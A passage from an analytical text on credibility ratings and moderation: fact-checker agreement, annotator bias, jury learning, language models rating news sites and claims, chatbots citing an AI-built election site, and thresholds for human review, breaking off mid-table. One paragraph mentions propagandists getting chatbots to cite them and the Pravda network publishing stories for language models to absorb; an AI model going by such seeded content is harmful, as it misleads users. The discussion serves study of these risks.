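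Uscinski's rejoinder would still stand if fact-checkers agreed perfectly, because they read each other's work. In 2021 PolitiFact checked a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack, and its article cited one that Snopes had published three days earlier. As Goldman's ratio implies, agreement is weak evidence if one organisation would have repeated the other's error. In this case PolitiFact did not simply follow Snopes, since it rated the claim false where Snopes had said "Unproven". Markowitz and colleagues checked ten statements themselves without consulting any fact-checking site. All four of them reached the published verdict on eight, and three of the four did so on the other two. Ten statements are very few, but shared bias is a poor explanation anyway for agreement on claims that anyone can check against the record, such as those about congressional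 salaries. It is a more serious worry for claims about what caused a recession.

### Do raters of news outlets agree?

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings that together covered 11,520 news sites. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. This shows substantial agreement about which sites are better than others, given that the sets used different criteria (NewsGuard's set, for example, used nine).

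Agreement about order doesn't guarantee similar scores. On a common scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), four of the sets rated some well-known sites as follows:

| Site | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Panel of fact-checkers | Academic compilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
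| Before It's News | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Experts sometimes agree about middling outlets, as the scores for Fox News show. But some rate Common Dreams, a left-wing site, as fairly good, while others rate it as almost worthless.

A fixed cut-off makes the choice of raters more important. Many researchers have adopted NewsGuard's threshold of 60 points out of 100. Lin and colleagues found that 80% of the sites rated by the panel of fact-checkers fell below the equivalent score of 0.60, compared with 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes. Part of this gap arises because the two chose different sites to rate. The panel rated only 60, most of them poor, while Ad Fontes rated 283, most of them good.

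Lin and colleagues combined the ratings into one score per site, which reduces the effect of any one rater's bias but preserves any bias that all the raters share. Other studies then use such ratings as reference labels. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* used published ratings to decide which links on seven platforms counted as low-quality. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) tested language models against NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, and called such ratings "operational gold standards".

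### Judgements of harm vary with the rater

In the influential study *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. They deliberately defined neither word. They also asked about the raters' politics and beliefs, using an established questionnaire on racial attitudes.

Raters who scored higher for racist beliefs found posts prejudiced against Black people less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). Conservatives also found these posts less offensive than liberals did, but were more likely to find harmless posts written in African American English offensive. The raters' race made less difference. Black raters gave the prejudiced posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters gave them 3.59.

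Some of this is unsurprising. One of the posts played down anti-Black racism, and the questionnaire measured much the same opinion, so people who held it were unlikely to call the post racist. This is still a problem for anyone who needs labels. Sap and colleagues found that on anti-Black posts, Perspective API, a popular tool for scoring toxicity, agreed more with people who scored high for racist beliefs than with other people.

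Raters' backgrounds affect their judgements, but the pattern depends on the task. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about American elections, ideology had the most influence on whether people labelled a post as speculation and less on whether they labelled it as hate speech. Conservatives used the "speculation" label less than others but the "hate speech" label more, which does not fit a general rule that conservatives tolerate more.

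Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, re-examined the data from Sap and colleagues, DICES and a larger toxicity study. They looked for polarisation, where answers gather around two or more separate points on the scale, and asked which groups accounted for it. Gender and race consistently explained part of it. The gaps were wider between groups further apart, such as very religious and irreligious people. But in the datasets with about five raters per comment, some polarisation remained no matter how the researchers divided the raters. They estimate that up to 20 raters per comment are enough for reliable results, several times as many as most datasets have.

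Members of the same group can disagree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that attitudes to reclaimed slurs vary within the communities those slurs target. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, warns that a person's group does not reliably predict the label that person will give.

### When the mix of raters decides the label

Suppose that group A makes up 70% of the raters and 30% of its members find a post harmful. Group B makes up the other 30%, and 90% of its members find the post harmful. The share of all raters who find it harmful is

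0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 90% = 48%

so the majority label is "not harmful". If each group has half the seats, the share is

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 90% = 60%

and the label becomes "harmful", although nobody has changed their mind. The label flips once group B holds more than a third of the seats. With a typical panel of five, drawn at random from the original pool, a majority would call the post harmful about 46% of the time, so the reference label would be little better than a coin toss.

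Neither mix is automatically fair. If the post insults group B, its members may recognise a coded phrase that group A misses, and they are the people it would hurt. Those are good reasons to give them more seats. But extra seats would shift the result just as much if group B were a politician's supporters and the post criticised the politician. In that case, the extra seats would help them suppress criticism. Someone has to explain why a group's view deserves more weight on a particular question.

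In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that makes explicit whose judgements serve as the right answers. They started with 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. Raters disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was toxic at all. The system learns to predict how each rater would respond to a comment none of them has seen, whereas an ordinary classifier learns a single combined answer for each comment.

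The operator then specifies a jury, for example twelve people, including six women and four Black people. The software fills the seats with matching raters from the dataset, predicts their votes, and repeats this for many other juries with the same makeup. It reports the median jury's verdict and how many juries would have decided differently. The operator can also vary the jury by subject, for example by including more women for comments about women.

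Toxicity scores in this dataset ran from 0 to 4. The system's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 on average. An ordinary classifier was off by 0.90 on average, and by 1.12 for Black raters. When Gordon and colleagues gave their system only the raters' group memberships, its average error was 0.81, so much of the improvement came from learning about individuals. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) continues this work with details such as raters' education, ideology and sexuality.

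Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 volunteer and community moderators, mostly from Discord and Reddit, to design juries. The 16 juries the researchers could analyse had 2.9 times the share of non-white members among the dataset's raters, and using them changed 14% of the classifications. This is good evidence that the choice of jury matters, but it can't show that the new classifications were better, because the only standard for judging them would be another jury's opinion.

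Somebody must still choose the jury, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge. They defend their method as progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor", but a less scrupulous operator could try different juries until one gave the desired verdict. The system also calculates the smallest change of seats that would reverse a decision. This helps an honest operator see how fragile a verdict is, but a dishonest one could use it to decide which jurors to replace. Operators can also select jurors only by characteristics that the original survey recorded.

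Unlike a person, a predicted juror can't listen to the other jurors or explain its vote. Predictions also depend partly on chance during training. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained toxicity classifiers repeatedly, changing only the random number that sets a model's starting point, and found that about 30% of verdicts could change. Some models gave different verdicts even on posts where human raters had been unanimous. Jury learning averages over many juries, but all of their votes come from the same trained model.

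Even so, an explicit jury is easier to challenge than a hidden one. The ordinary classifier in this study also had a jury in effect, made up of the people who had rated the comments, 74% of whom were white. If a platform published how it had allocated its jury seats, users could at least argue about the allocation. A bridging algorithm needs no fixed seats because it relies on approval from people who usually disagree, but its designers still have to decide whose disagreement counts.

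## How language models judge credibility

A platform can test a language model against reference labels that people have produced. A high score doesn't show how the model reached its verdicts, which matters when it has to judge a website or claim that nobody has rated.

### What goes into a verdict

A language model writes by repeatedly calculating how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. If someone asks whether a news site is reliable, the model normally gives the answer that its training has made most likely.

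A model's training text includes a great deal of comment about well-known outlets, so the model can rate a famous newspaper from its name alone. It has far less information about obscure sites. In *Large language models can rate news outlet credibility* (2023, last revised 2025), Yang and Menczer asked nine models to rate news sites from their names. The larger models more often declined to rate little-known sites, while the smaller ones made more mistakes.

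Many chatbots can also search the web. The software retrieves pages and adds their text to the model's input before it answers. The model's judgment then depends on which pages the search found, and the model can accurately summarise an unreliable page.

A model's verdicts also depend on how the request is worded, including which answers it allows. DeVerna and colleagues describe an earlier study in which GPT-3 matched nearly 70% of PolitiFact's verdicts when it only had to choose between true and false. On PolitiFact's six-point scale, it correctly rated 47% of the "Mostly true" claims and 10% of the "True" ones. Random guessing would be right half the time with two options and about 17% of the time with six, so the simpler test partly made the model look more capable than it was.

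The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports that models also judged identical texts differently depending on who had supposedly written them. They rated texts much lower when the author was said to be Chinese, and generally rated texts attributed to humans above those attributed to other AI systems. The university suggests evaluating each text twice, with and without naming the source. This is good advice for marking essays, where the author's nationality should make no difference, but it is less clearly right for judging credibility, because a source's record is evidence about its next claim.

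### How closely models match expert ratings

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo et al., 2025), the journal version of *Decoding AI Judgment*, compared six models' credibility ratings of news sites with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the 7,715 English-language sites on the initial list, 2,302 provided enough home-page text to use; many of the others had closed or blocked the download software. All six models gave usable answers for 2,286 of these, of which NewsGuard rated 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

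The six models, all now old, were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.1 405B. Each read the text of a home page, classified the site as reliable or unreliable, placed it on a political scale from left to right, and listed keywords to explain its answer. The researchers left "reliable" undefined to see what the models would do without a definition.

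The models identified between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites. GPT-4o mini classified 32% of them as unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick classified 35% as unreliable.

Those false positives would matter more on a real platform than in the study, where nearly half the sites were unreliable. Suppose one site in ten is unreliable, and a model flags 95% of the unreliable sites but also 32% of the reliable ones. Out of 1,000 sites, it would flag 95 unreliable ones and 288 reliable ones, so about three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong.

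Part of the mismatch probably comes from the design of the test. A home page rarely shows whether a site corrects its errors or who finances it, and NewsGuard gives points for both. Some sites are also harder to classify. On 916 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had also rated, the models often agreed with more than 90% of its "Low" and "High" credibility ratings, but they disagreed with each other about the "Medium" ones. GPT-4o mini called 75% of those unreliable, while Gemini divided them more evenly. Human fact-checkers also disagree about the middle of the scale.

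Among the sites that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models also wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues doubt that this reflects a partisan preference. They think extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training text, so models may mistake ordinary conservative journalism for conspiracy sites that use some of the same vocabulary. The keywords that the models listed for sites they called unreliable fit this explanation, since they often included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". Whatever the cause, the models would still wrongly label a careful conservative outlet. Critics who already think NewsGuard is unfair to the right would have to conclude that these models are even more unfair.

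Yang and Menczer found a similar slant with a different method. They gave the models only the sites' names and compared the answers with the combined expert ratings that Lin and colleagues had assembled. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) reports that the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.79 with each other but only 0.50 with the experts'. A separate paper by Yang and Menczer found that models tend to rate left-leaning sites as more credible.

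Some pairs of expert rating sets agreed less than a correlation of 0.50, so that figure is better than it sounds. The higher correlation between the models may be more worrying, because it suggests that they share something the experts don't, so a second model is not a fully independent check on the first.

The slant seems to vary by country. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) found that every model's ratings of American outlets were closest to the perceptions of centre-left people, but found no such uniform pattern for German outlets.

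### Judging or sounding like a judge

Loru and colleagues argue that a model can agree with experts without following the same process. They coined the word "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when a plausible answer replaces a verified one. A NewsGuard analyst looks for a corrections page and asks the publisher about it, whereas a model, they suggest, may only produce the words that usually accompany a rating.

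Their best evidence comes from taking the home pages away. They gave two models nothing but each site's web address and measured the results with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls sharply if either precision or recall is low. Gemini scored 0.86 with the home page and 0.78 without it. GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 with the page and 0.77 without it, so reading the page made almost no difference.

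This shows that the models relied heavily on what they had already learned. They may still have been judging, because a professional rater could also classify many famous sites from their addresses, and a reputation is often well earned. But a reputation can also be second-hand. Media Bias/Fact Check publishes its ratings on the web, so they may well have been in the models' training data. If so, the models' agreement with the ratings is like the agreement between Goldman's follower and guru, and adds little evidence that either is right. A model working from memory would also miss a respected local paper's decline under a new owner.

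Loru and colleagues then had software and people follow the same procedure. The software was a group of agents, AI programs that carry out a task in several steps, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The first agent had seen only the site's address when it chose five of six criteria and ranked them. Two more fetched the home page and up to two articles. Five others each scored the site on one criterion, from 1 to 5, and a final agent turned their assessments into a verdict. The human participants were 50 people without professional training. The comparison covered only 27 Italian-language sites because others blocked the software.

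The agents identified every unreliable site but rejected many reliable ones. The people matched NewsGuard's ratings about as often as random guessing would. Of the sites that the people called reliable, the agents called 77% unreliable.

People and the agents both nearly always put factual accuracy first. After that, the agents gave high priority to whether a site disclosed its owners, as professional fact-checkers do, while people cared more about emotional language and the quality of the writing. Loru and colleagues think people probably chose accuracy through deliberate reasoning and the model through learned associations between words. They may be right, but the rankings can't confirm it, since both groups made the same choice. In this test, human deliberation also led to worse verdicts than the model's by NewsGuard's standard.

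One of the researchers goes further in Scientific American, writing that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place" and can't check its output against the world. Classification scores won't settle the hard question of whether a model represents truth. The claim about checking is easier to test because it depends on what tools the model has.

Eldifrawi and colleagues tried to make a model rate sites without relying on their reputations. They collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites and gave them to Llama 3.3 without naming the site. For each article, the model compared the content with Google search results and looked for propaganda, political bias and a misleading headline. A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, then combined these findings into a rating for the site.

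Recent articles counted for more. Each article's weight was

1 ÷ (years between it and the site's newest article + 1)

so if the newest article dated from 2026, one from 2024 would have a weight of a third. Suppose a site published two accurate articles in 2024 and a misleading one in 2026. The accurate articles weigh two-thirds together and the misleading one weighs 1, so misleading material makes up 60% of the total although it is only one article in three. A site that has recently got worse can't depend on its old reputation.

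With these weights, the system matched Media Bias/Fact Check's five-level factuality ratings for 95% of sites, and without them for 90%. An earlier method that relied on the model's own knowledge matched 85%, and most of its mistakes were on 30 sites that appeared after the model's release. This is good evidence that a model can do more than repeat reputations if its designers make it examine articles. But the decision tree learned from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, so it would reproduce any errors in them.

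### Political claims and the evidence supplied

DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024. The models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3. Some, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, reasoned at length before answering, and some could search the web. All had to rate each claim on PolitiFact's scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or indicate that there wasn't enough information.

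The researchers calculated an F1 score for each of the six verdicts and averaged them, so that rare verdicts counted as much as common ones. Standard models working from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Extended reasoning raised scores by 0.06 on average, though one model did slightly worse with it. This makes sense, because a model that doesn't know how a senator voted can't find out by reasoning.

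Web search helped some models a great deal. It raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, though 46% of GPT-4o's answers cited the PolitiFact article that contained the verdict. Google's models did worse with search than without it. They rarely cited a page, so they may have retrieved little useful information.

Language models improved most at fact-checking when they were given article summaries from a database, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. For each claim, the software found the three, six or nine most similar summaries and gave them to the model. The best score rose from 0.27 without the summaries to 0.90 with them.

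That result is weaker evidence of judgement than it seems, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top three 96% of the time. A model could therefore score well by finding the matching claim and copying the verdict. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their reasoning about it. They may be right, but a better test would supply the evidence without the verdict. The experiment shows that models can apply an existing fact-check to a repeated claim, which is useful because false claims often come back. It provides little evidence of how well models judge new claims, such as those made the morning after a disaster, before any fact-checker has published anything.

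### 82 photographs overnight

Those 15 models are now at least a year and a half old, and newer systems can do much more of the investigation themselves. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes one. Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, tuned an AI agent on a couple of hundred examples. He then gave it 82 photographs circulating on X, some authentic and some fake, and left it running overnight in November.

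One picture supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the children and found an announcement from the publisher that the Xbox edition would reach North American shops in June 2005, so the scene couldn't have taken place in 2004.

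Another picture showed the actor John Cena in a red floral dress. The agent traced it to a press photograph from a film set in Melbourne, in which Cena wore a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. The paper in his hand, a truck's taillight and a white car were the same in both pictures, so somebody had altered the clothes.

An agent that looks up a release date is checking a claim against outside evidence, whether or not it can hold beliefs. This differs from the shallow process that Loru and colleagues describe. The agent also provides links, so readers can check the claim about the Xbox themselves.

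Caulfield read all 82 reports and called them brilliant, but he built the system, chose which examples to publish and didn't give an error rate. He also says the work still needs human validation. The software couldn't read SynthID, an invisible watermark in some AI-generated images, so he checked a couple of pictures for it by hand. He expects every fact-checker to be supervising a largely automated process by the middle of 2027. This seems plausible for photographs, where an original or a date often settles the matter, but outside evidence is less decisive in judging whether a report was fair.

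### The same text, different verdicts

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular post. If each is right about 90 posts in 100, their 10 errors may fall on different posts. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and Gomez and colleagues found it in 2024 when they retrained their toxicity classifiers. Those classifiers used RoBERTa, a small language model by today's standards, so the share of classifications that changed may differ in current systems.

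They compared the effect to a judge who decides cases by tossing a coin. Verdicts on posts about LGBTQ subjects changed more often than verdicts on posts that raters had tagged as hostile to women or to men. A user who appeals cannot discover that chance played a part, because the random choice happened during training and the finished classifier gives the same answer every time.

Differences between companies' products can be much larger. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, built more than 1.3 million sentences by inserting the names of 125 groups into the same hateful, neutral and positive phrases. They ran them through seven systems, including general-purpose models and specialised moderation services, each of which scored the text from 0 to 1. Averages for six of the systems show how far the target of the same hateful phrases affected the score:

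| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective API | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Some of these differences may only be a matter of scale. A score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing in two systems, and a platform could compensate for a system that scores everything high by raising its threshold. But that wouldn't remove the differences between groups. OpenAI's moderation service gave the lowest score in the first column and the second highest in the other, so a platform that switched to it from GPT-4o would change which groups it protected, even if the total number of removals stayed the same.

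Fasching and Lelkes didn't define hate speech for the general-purpose models, because they wanted to see what each one would classify as hate speech. Many written policies protect religion but not political opinion, so a large gap between the two columns could be correct under one policy and wrong under another. The experiment therefore can't determine which system is best, but it does show that a platform that buys a moderation service without supplying a policy ends up applying someone else's idea of hate speech.

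### One model on many platforms

Inconsistency has one advantage, which is that a person whose post one platform wrongly removes may be able to publish it on another. Suppose five platforms use different systems, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly removing a certain kind of legitimate post. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five remove the same post is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

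or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model with the same policy and threshold, they make the same mistakes, and the chance is one in ten. The average number of wrongful removals is identical in both cases. But with a shared model, the same people lose their posts everywhere, and they can't escape by moving. Gomez and colleagues use the term "algorithmic leviathan" for this kind of situation, in which one system has excessive control over people's freedoms.

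Human moderators also make many mistakes, but a tired reviewer and a new one will usually make different ones. A model that misreads a dialect will make the same mistake in every post that uses it, on every service that runs the model.

Buying from several suppliers gives less protection if their models have learned from similar text. Yang and Menczer found high agreement, which suggests that this is a problem for source ratings, but the hate speech results varied much more. Gomez and colleagues note that a platform could also train several models and take a majority vote. That makes the verdict depend less on chance, but it would not correct an error that all the models learned from the same reference labels.

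### Who chose the sources in a chatbot's answer?

A reader who sees a NewsGuard score knows that somebody has judged the site. A chatbot that answers a question with three links has also chosen some sources over others, but it usually shows only the result. It might not assess credibility separately when choosing them. Search software finds pages that seem relevant, and the model uses those that help it answer.

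In autumn 2026 this process made the Ballot Brief, a one-person website, a leading source on the American midterm elections. Ben Torres Ezrick, who had held senior jobs at Google, Zoom and the video site Rumble, used AI agents to compile the site's profiles of thousands of candidates. He hoped both chatbots and people would read it.

*How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes a test in which *Washington Post* reporters asked six companies' chatbots for a voter guide for an address in each of the 3,100 US counties. ChatGPT cited a website called the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. The site was ChatGPT's top source in September. The site's mistakes included merging two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile and crediting Senator Jon Husted with supporting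 a bill that had passed before he took office. Copilot repeated the claim about Husted.

Chatbots often cited two other new sites that depended almost entirely on AI. In Georgia, ChatGPT took a wrong congressional district from a site whose owner said, "I'm just a guy with a laptop" (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). Across more than 3,000 guides, the chatbots named no congressional district in 48% and the wrong one in 22% of the rest, so only about two guides in five gave the right district.

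Nobody appears to have judged the Ballot Brief credible before chatbots began to rely on it. Ezrick said he tries to be accurate but never meant the site to be a voter's only resource. OpenAI said ChatGPT shows its sources so that people can "assess the reliability of the information themselves". This leaves voters to judge the sources, though they probably asked a chatbot to avoid reading a dozen websites. Google said its systems automatically compare claims with trusted data sources, and Microsoft said it was looking into the results. None of the companies' published replies named a person or procedure that had approved the site.

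Amazon came closest to describing a human decision when it said that Alexa is designed to draw on established sources such as the Associated Press and Ballotpedia, a long-running election site with a staff of about 90. Yet Alexa+ gave the wrong district for more than one address in five, so a list of good sources doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will use them well. For a time, ChatGPT couldn't read Ballotpedia, the more reliable site, because faulty security settings at Ballotpedia had accidentally blocked it.

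The founder of one of the other new sites thinks chatbots cite it because it cites its sources. Chua (2026), in *Where Truth Lies*, agrees that the systems favored "structure rather than reliability". This is a guess, since outsiders can't inspect the software, but it fits the facts. It suggests that propagandists have an easy method available, because they no longer need to win an audience if they can get a chatbot to cite them. Chua points to the Pravda network, a group of sites that has published millions of stories designed for language models to absorb.

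Earlier research on fact-checking was more reassuring. In the test by DeVerna and colleagues, nearly 99% of the NewsGuard-rated sources that OpenAI's search models cited were at least "Generally Credible", though these sources leaned left overall. But a new one-person site would normally have no rating, so the analysis would have excluded it. PolitiFact had also written about every claim in the test, whereas few reliable sites compare the candidates in every county.

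After the *Post* showed OpenAI its results, ChatGPT's citations of the Ballot Brief fell from 22% to 4%. Copilot cited it less after the story appeared, according to Chua, while Claude had begun to cite it more. Journalists were the first outsiders known to have assessed the site, and their findings had an effect within days. OpenAI did not say in its published statements what test the site had failed, so its demotion, like its earlier rise, was unexplained.

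ChatGPT now also includes details of registration, deadlines and voting locations that people at Democracy Works, a non-profit group, compile with state and local officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). This is a sensible solution for facts that officials can confirm, but officials won't judge which candidate has the better record on housing. States United Democracy Center also found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's election website less than half the time.

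A company could keep a list of approved sites, but Chua objects that this would favour established names, and asks who would choose between *The Guardian* and Fox News. Chua would rather give an agent a written series of checks, such as when a site began, who works there, how it corrects errors and what others have written about it. Anyone could then read the record and dispute a step. Somebody would still have to choose the checks, and the choice would affect which sites passed. The Ballot Brief might have passed a check for a named founder and failed one for staff size, but so might an honest local news site with a single reporter.

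## Which cases reach a person

None of the chatbot companies described a step where a person would have checked the Ballot Brief. Social media platforms usually have such a step, and a rule based on the software's scores determines which posts reach it. The rule is mostly arithmetic, but some of its numbers are judgements about how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Rare violations and false alarms

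Suppose users publish 10 million posts a day and 1% of them break a rule. A classifier catches 95% of those posts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Doesn't break it | 198,000 | 9,702,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Total | 293,000 | 9,707,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only about 32% of the flags are correct, although the classifier judges about 98% of all posts correctly. Harmless posts are so common that the 2% of them it wrongly flags outnumber the violations. If only one post in a thousand broke the rule, the same classifier would produce 9,500 correct flags and 199,800 wrong ones, so fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct.

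A platform that removed every flagged post would delete 198,000 legitimate ones a day. If a reviewer can judge a thousand posts a day, checking every flagged post would take 293 reviewers, compared with 10,000 to read every post.

The platform could raise the threshold instead. The classifier might then catch 70% of violations and wrongly flag only 0.1% of other posts. About 88% of its 79,900 flags would be right, but 30,000 violations would stay up.

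Using both thresholds is often better than choosing one. The software automatically removes the 79,900 posts above the higher threshold, and reviewers look at the 213,100 posts between the two, which include 25,000 violations. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a similar arrangement, in which software could remove a post when a violation was "near-certain", and less certain cases went to reviewers.

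### When a review is worth its cost

A platform can calculate where the two thresholds should go. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule. If the software acts alone, its expected costs are

leaving the post up: p × cost of a miss

removing the post: (1 − p) × cost of a wrongful removal

and it should choose whichever is smaller. Asking a person costs the price of the review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. The software should therefore defer when

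smaller of the two costs above > cost of review + reviewer's expected error cost

Suppose that either error causes a loss of 10 units, a review causes a loss of 1, and reviewers are wrong 10% of the time. The expected loss from reviewer error is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the total expected loss from asking a person is 2. Leaving the post up has an expected loss above 2 when p is above 0.2, and removing it has an expected loss above 2 when p is below 0.8. People should therefore review posts with p between 0.2 and 0.8.

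Now suppose a miss costs 40, perhaps because the rule concerns posts that encourage suicide. Some of the reviewer's mistakes will also be misses, so the expected error cost becomes 0.1 × (40p + 10(1 − p)), or 1 + 3p. Adding the price of the review gives 2 + 3p. The thresholds are then

40p = 2 + 3p, so p ≈ 0.05

10(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, so p ≈ 0.62

The same method gives the ranges for other costs:

| Cost of a miss | Cost of a wrongful removal | Posts that should go to a person |
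|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | p from 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 40 | 10 | p from 0.05 to 0.62 |
| 10 | 40 | p from 0.38 to 0.95 |
| 100 | 100 | p from 0.11 to 0.89 |

A post with a 70% chance of breaking the rule goes to a person if missing a violation and wrongly removing a post are equally bad, but the software removes it without human review if a miss is four times as bad. The classifier and the reviewers are the same in both cases, so a value judgement determines whether a person reviews the post, much as Rudner's argument implies.

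Watching violent videos all day harms people, and a platform that counts this harm as well as reviewers' wages will send them fewer such videos. If it gives a review a weight of 3 instead of 1, and both errors a weight of 10, the range in which a video goes to a reviewer shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6.

The reviewers' accuracy also matters. With a review cost of 1 again, reviewers who are wrong 30% of the time should also see only posts between 0.4 and 0.6. If they are wrong 40% of the time, no post is worth sending to them. The calculation also assumes that reviewers are equally reliable on every post, which is generous, since posts that are hard for software to judge may well be hard for people too.

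Reviewers then need to know which cases to review first. Two of the factors Meta uses, severity and speed of sharing, fit the deferral rule well because both make a missed violation more harmful. The likelihood of a violation fits less obviously, because when the two errors are equally bad, a review is most valuable at p = 0.5 rather than near 0.8. But if posts stay up while they wait for review, a probable violation does more harm in that time than a doubtful one, which is a good reason to review it sooner.

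### When the scores mislead

The deferral rule needs calibrated scores. For example, about 90% of the posts scored 0.9 should violate the platform's rules. A platform can check this by grouping posts by score, having people label a sample from each group, and comparing the share of violations with the scores. Suppose only 60% of the posts scored 0.9 are violations. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, the software still removes every post scored 0.9 without asking a person, and 40% of those removals are mistakes. The average loss is 4 units a post, twice the loss from asking a person.

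Scores can become miscalibrated even if the software doesn't change. Suppose that 1% of all posts normally break a rule, and that half of the posts scored 0.5 are violations. During a riot, 10% of posts might break the rule. If violations and ordinary posts otherwise look the same as before, about 92% of posts scored 0.5 would then be violations. The software would keep sending these near-certain cases to reviewers just when they have the most work.

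A score can also be accurate on average but badly wrong for some users. Suppose seven in eight of the posts scored 0.85 are in English, and 90% of those break the rule. The rest are in a language for which the developers had few examples, and only half of those break it. Overall, 85% of the posts break the rule, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. But the software removes all of them without review, including the half of the posts in the other language that are legitimate.

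No threshold based on a model's confidence will send its confident mistakes to a person. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that in 2025 Meta began using language models to remove posts from review queues when "highly confident" that they broke no rule. This saves reviewers a lot of pointless work, but it also keeps them from seeing the posts that the model confidently misread.

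The remedy is to send reviewers a random sample of the posts that the software classified with high confidence. The sample has to be large when violations are rare. In the example of 10 million posts, the 9,707,000 unflagged posts contain 5,000 violations, or about one in 1,940. Reviewers who checked 10,000 of them at random would find about five. A platform can find more by sampling more heavily from posts that users have reported or that are spreading fast, but it must correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates the total number of violations.

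In languages with little data, developers have fewer examples for training the classifier and fewer labels for finding its errors. If reviewers label 20 removals in a language and judge 18 correct, the measured precision is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that when a category has too few samples, the company uses the precision of the next broader category. This is a reasonable way to estimate a worldwide total, but applied to a small language, it would hide the problem that its speakers might be complaining about.

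For such a language, a cautious platform would have people review cases across a wider range of scores. But the reviewers would need to read the language, and they may be the hardest to hire.

### Meta's move to AI review

Meta's use of reviewers has changed considerably since 2020. In January 2025 it reduced automated enforcement against less severe violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved, while the amount of violating content had stayed largely unchanged for most problem areas. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that mistakes fell because Meta was enforcing less. The arithmetic partly supports this, since a platform that removes half as many posts with the same precision will make half as many wrongful removals, even if its software hasn't improved.

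On 19 March 2026 Meta announced a larger change. Over the next few years, more advanced AI systems would take over much of the work of enforcement, and the company would rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that had supplied moderators. Meta (2026) supported the plan with results from early tests:

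| Task | Reported result | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping scams that steal login details | Caught 5,000 attempts a day that no review team had caught | How many attempts the system missed |
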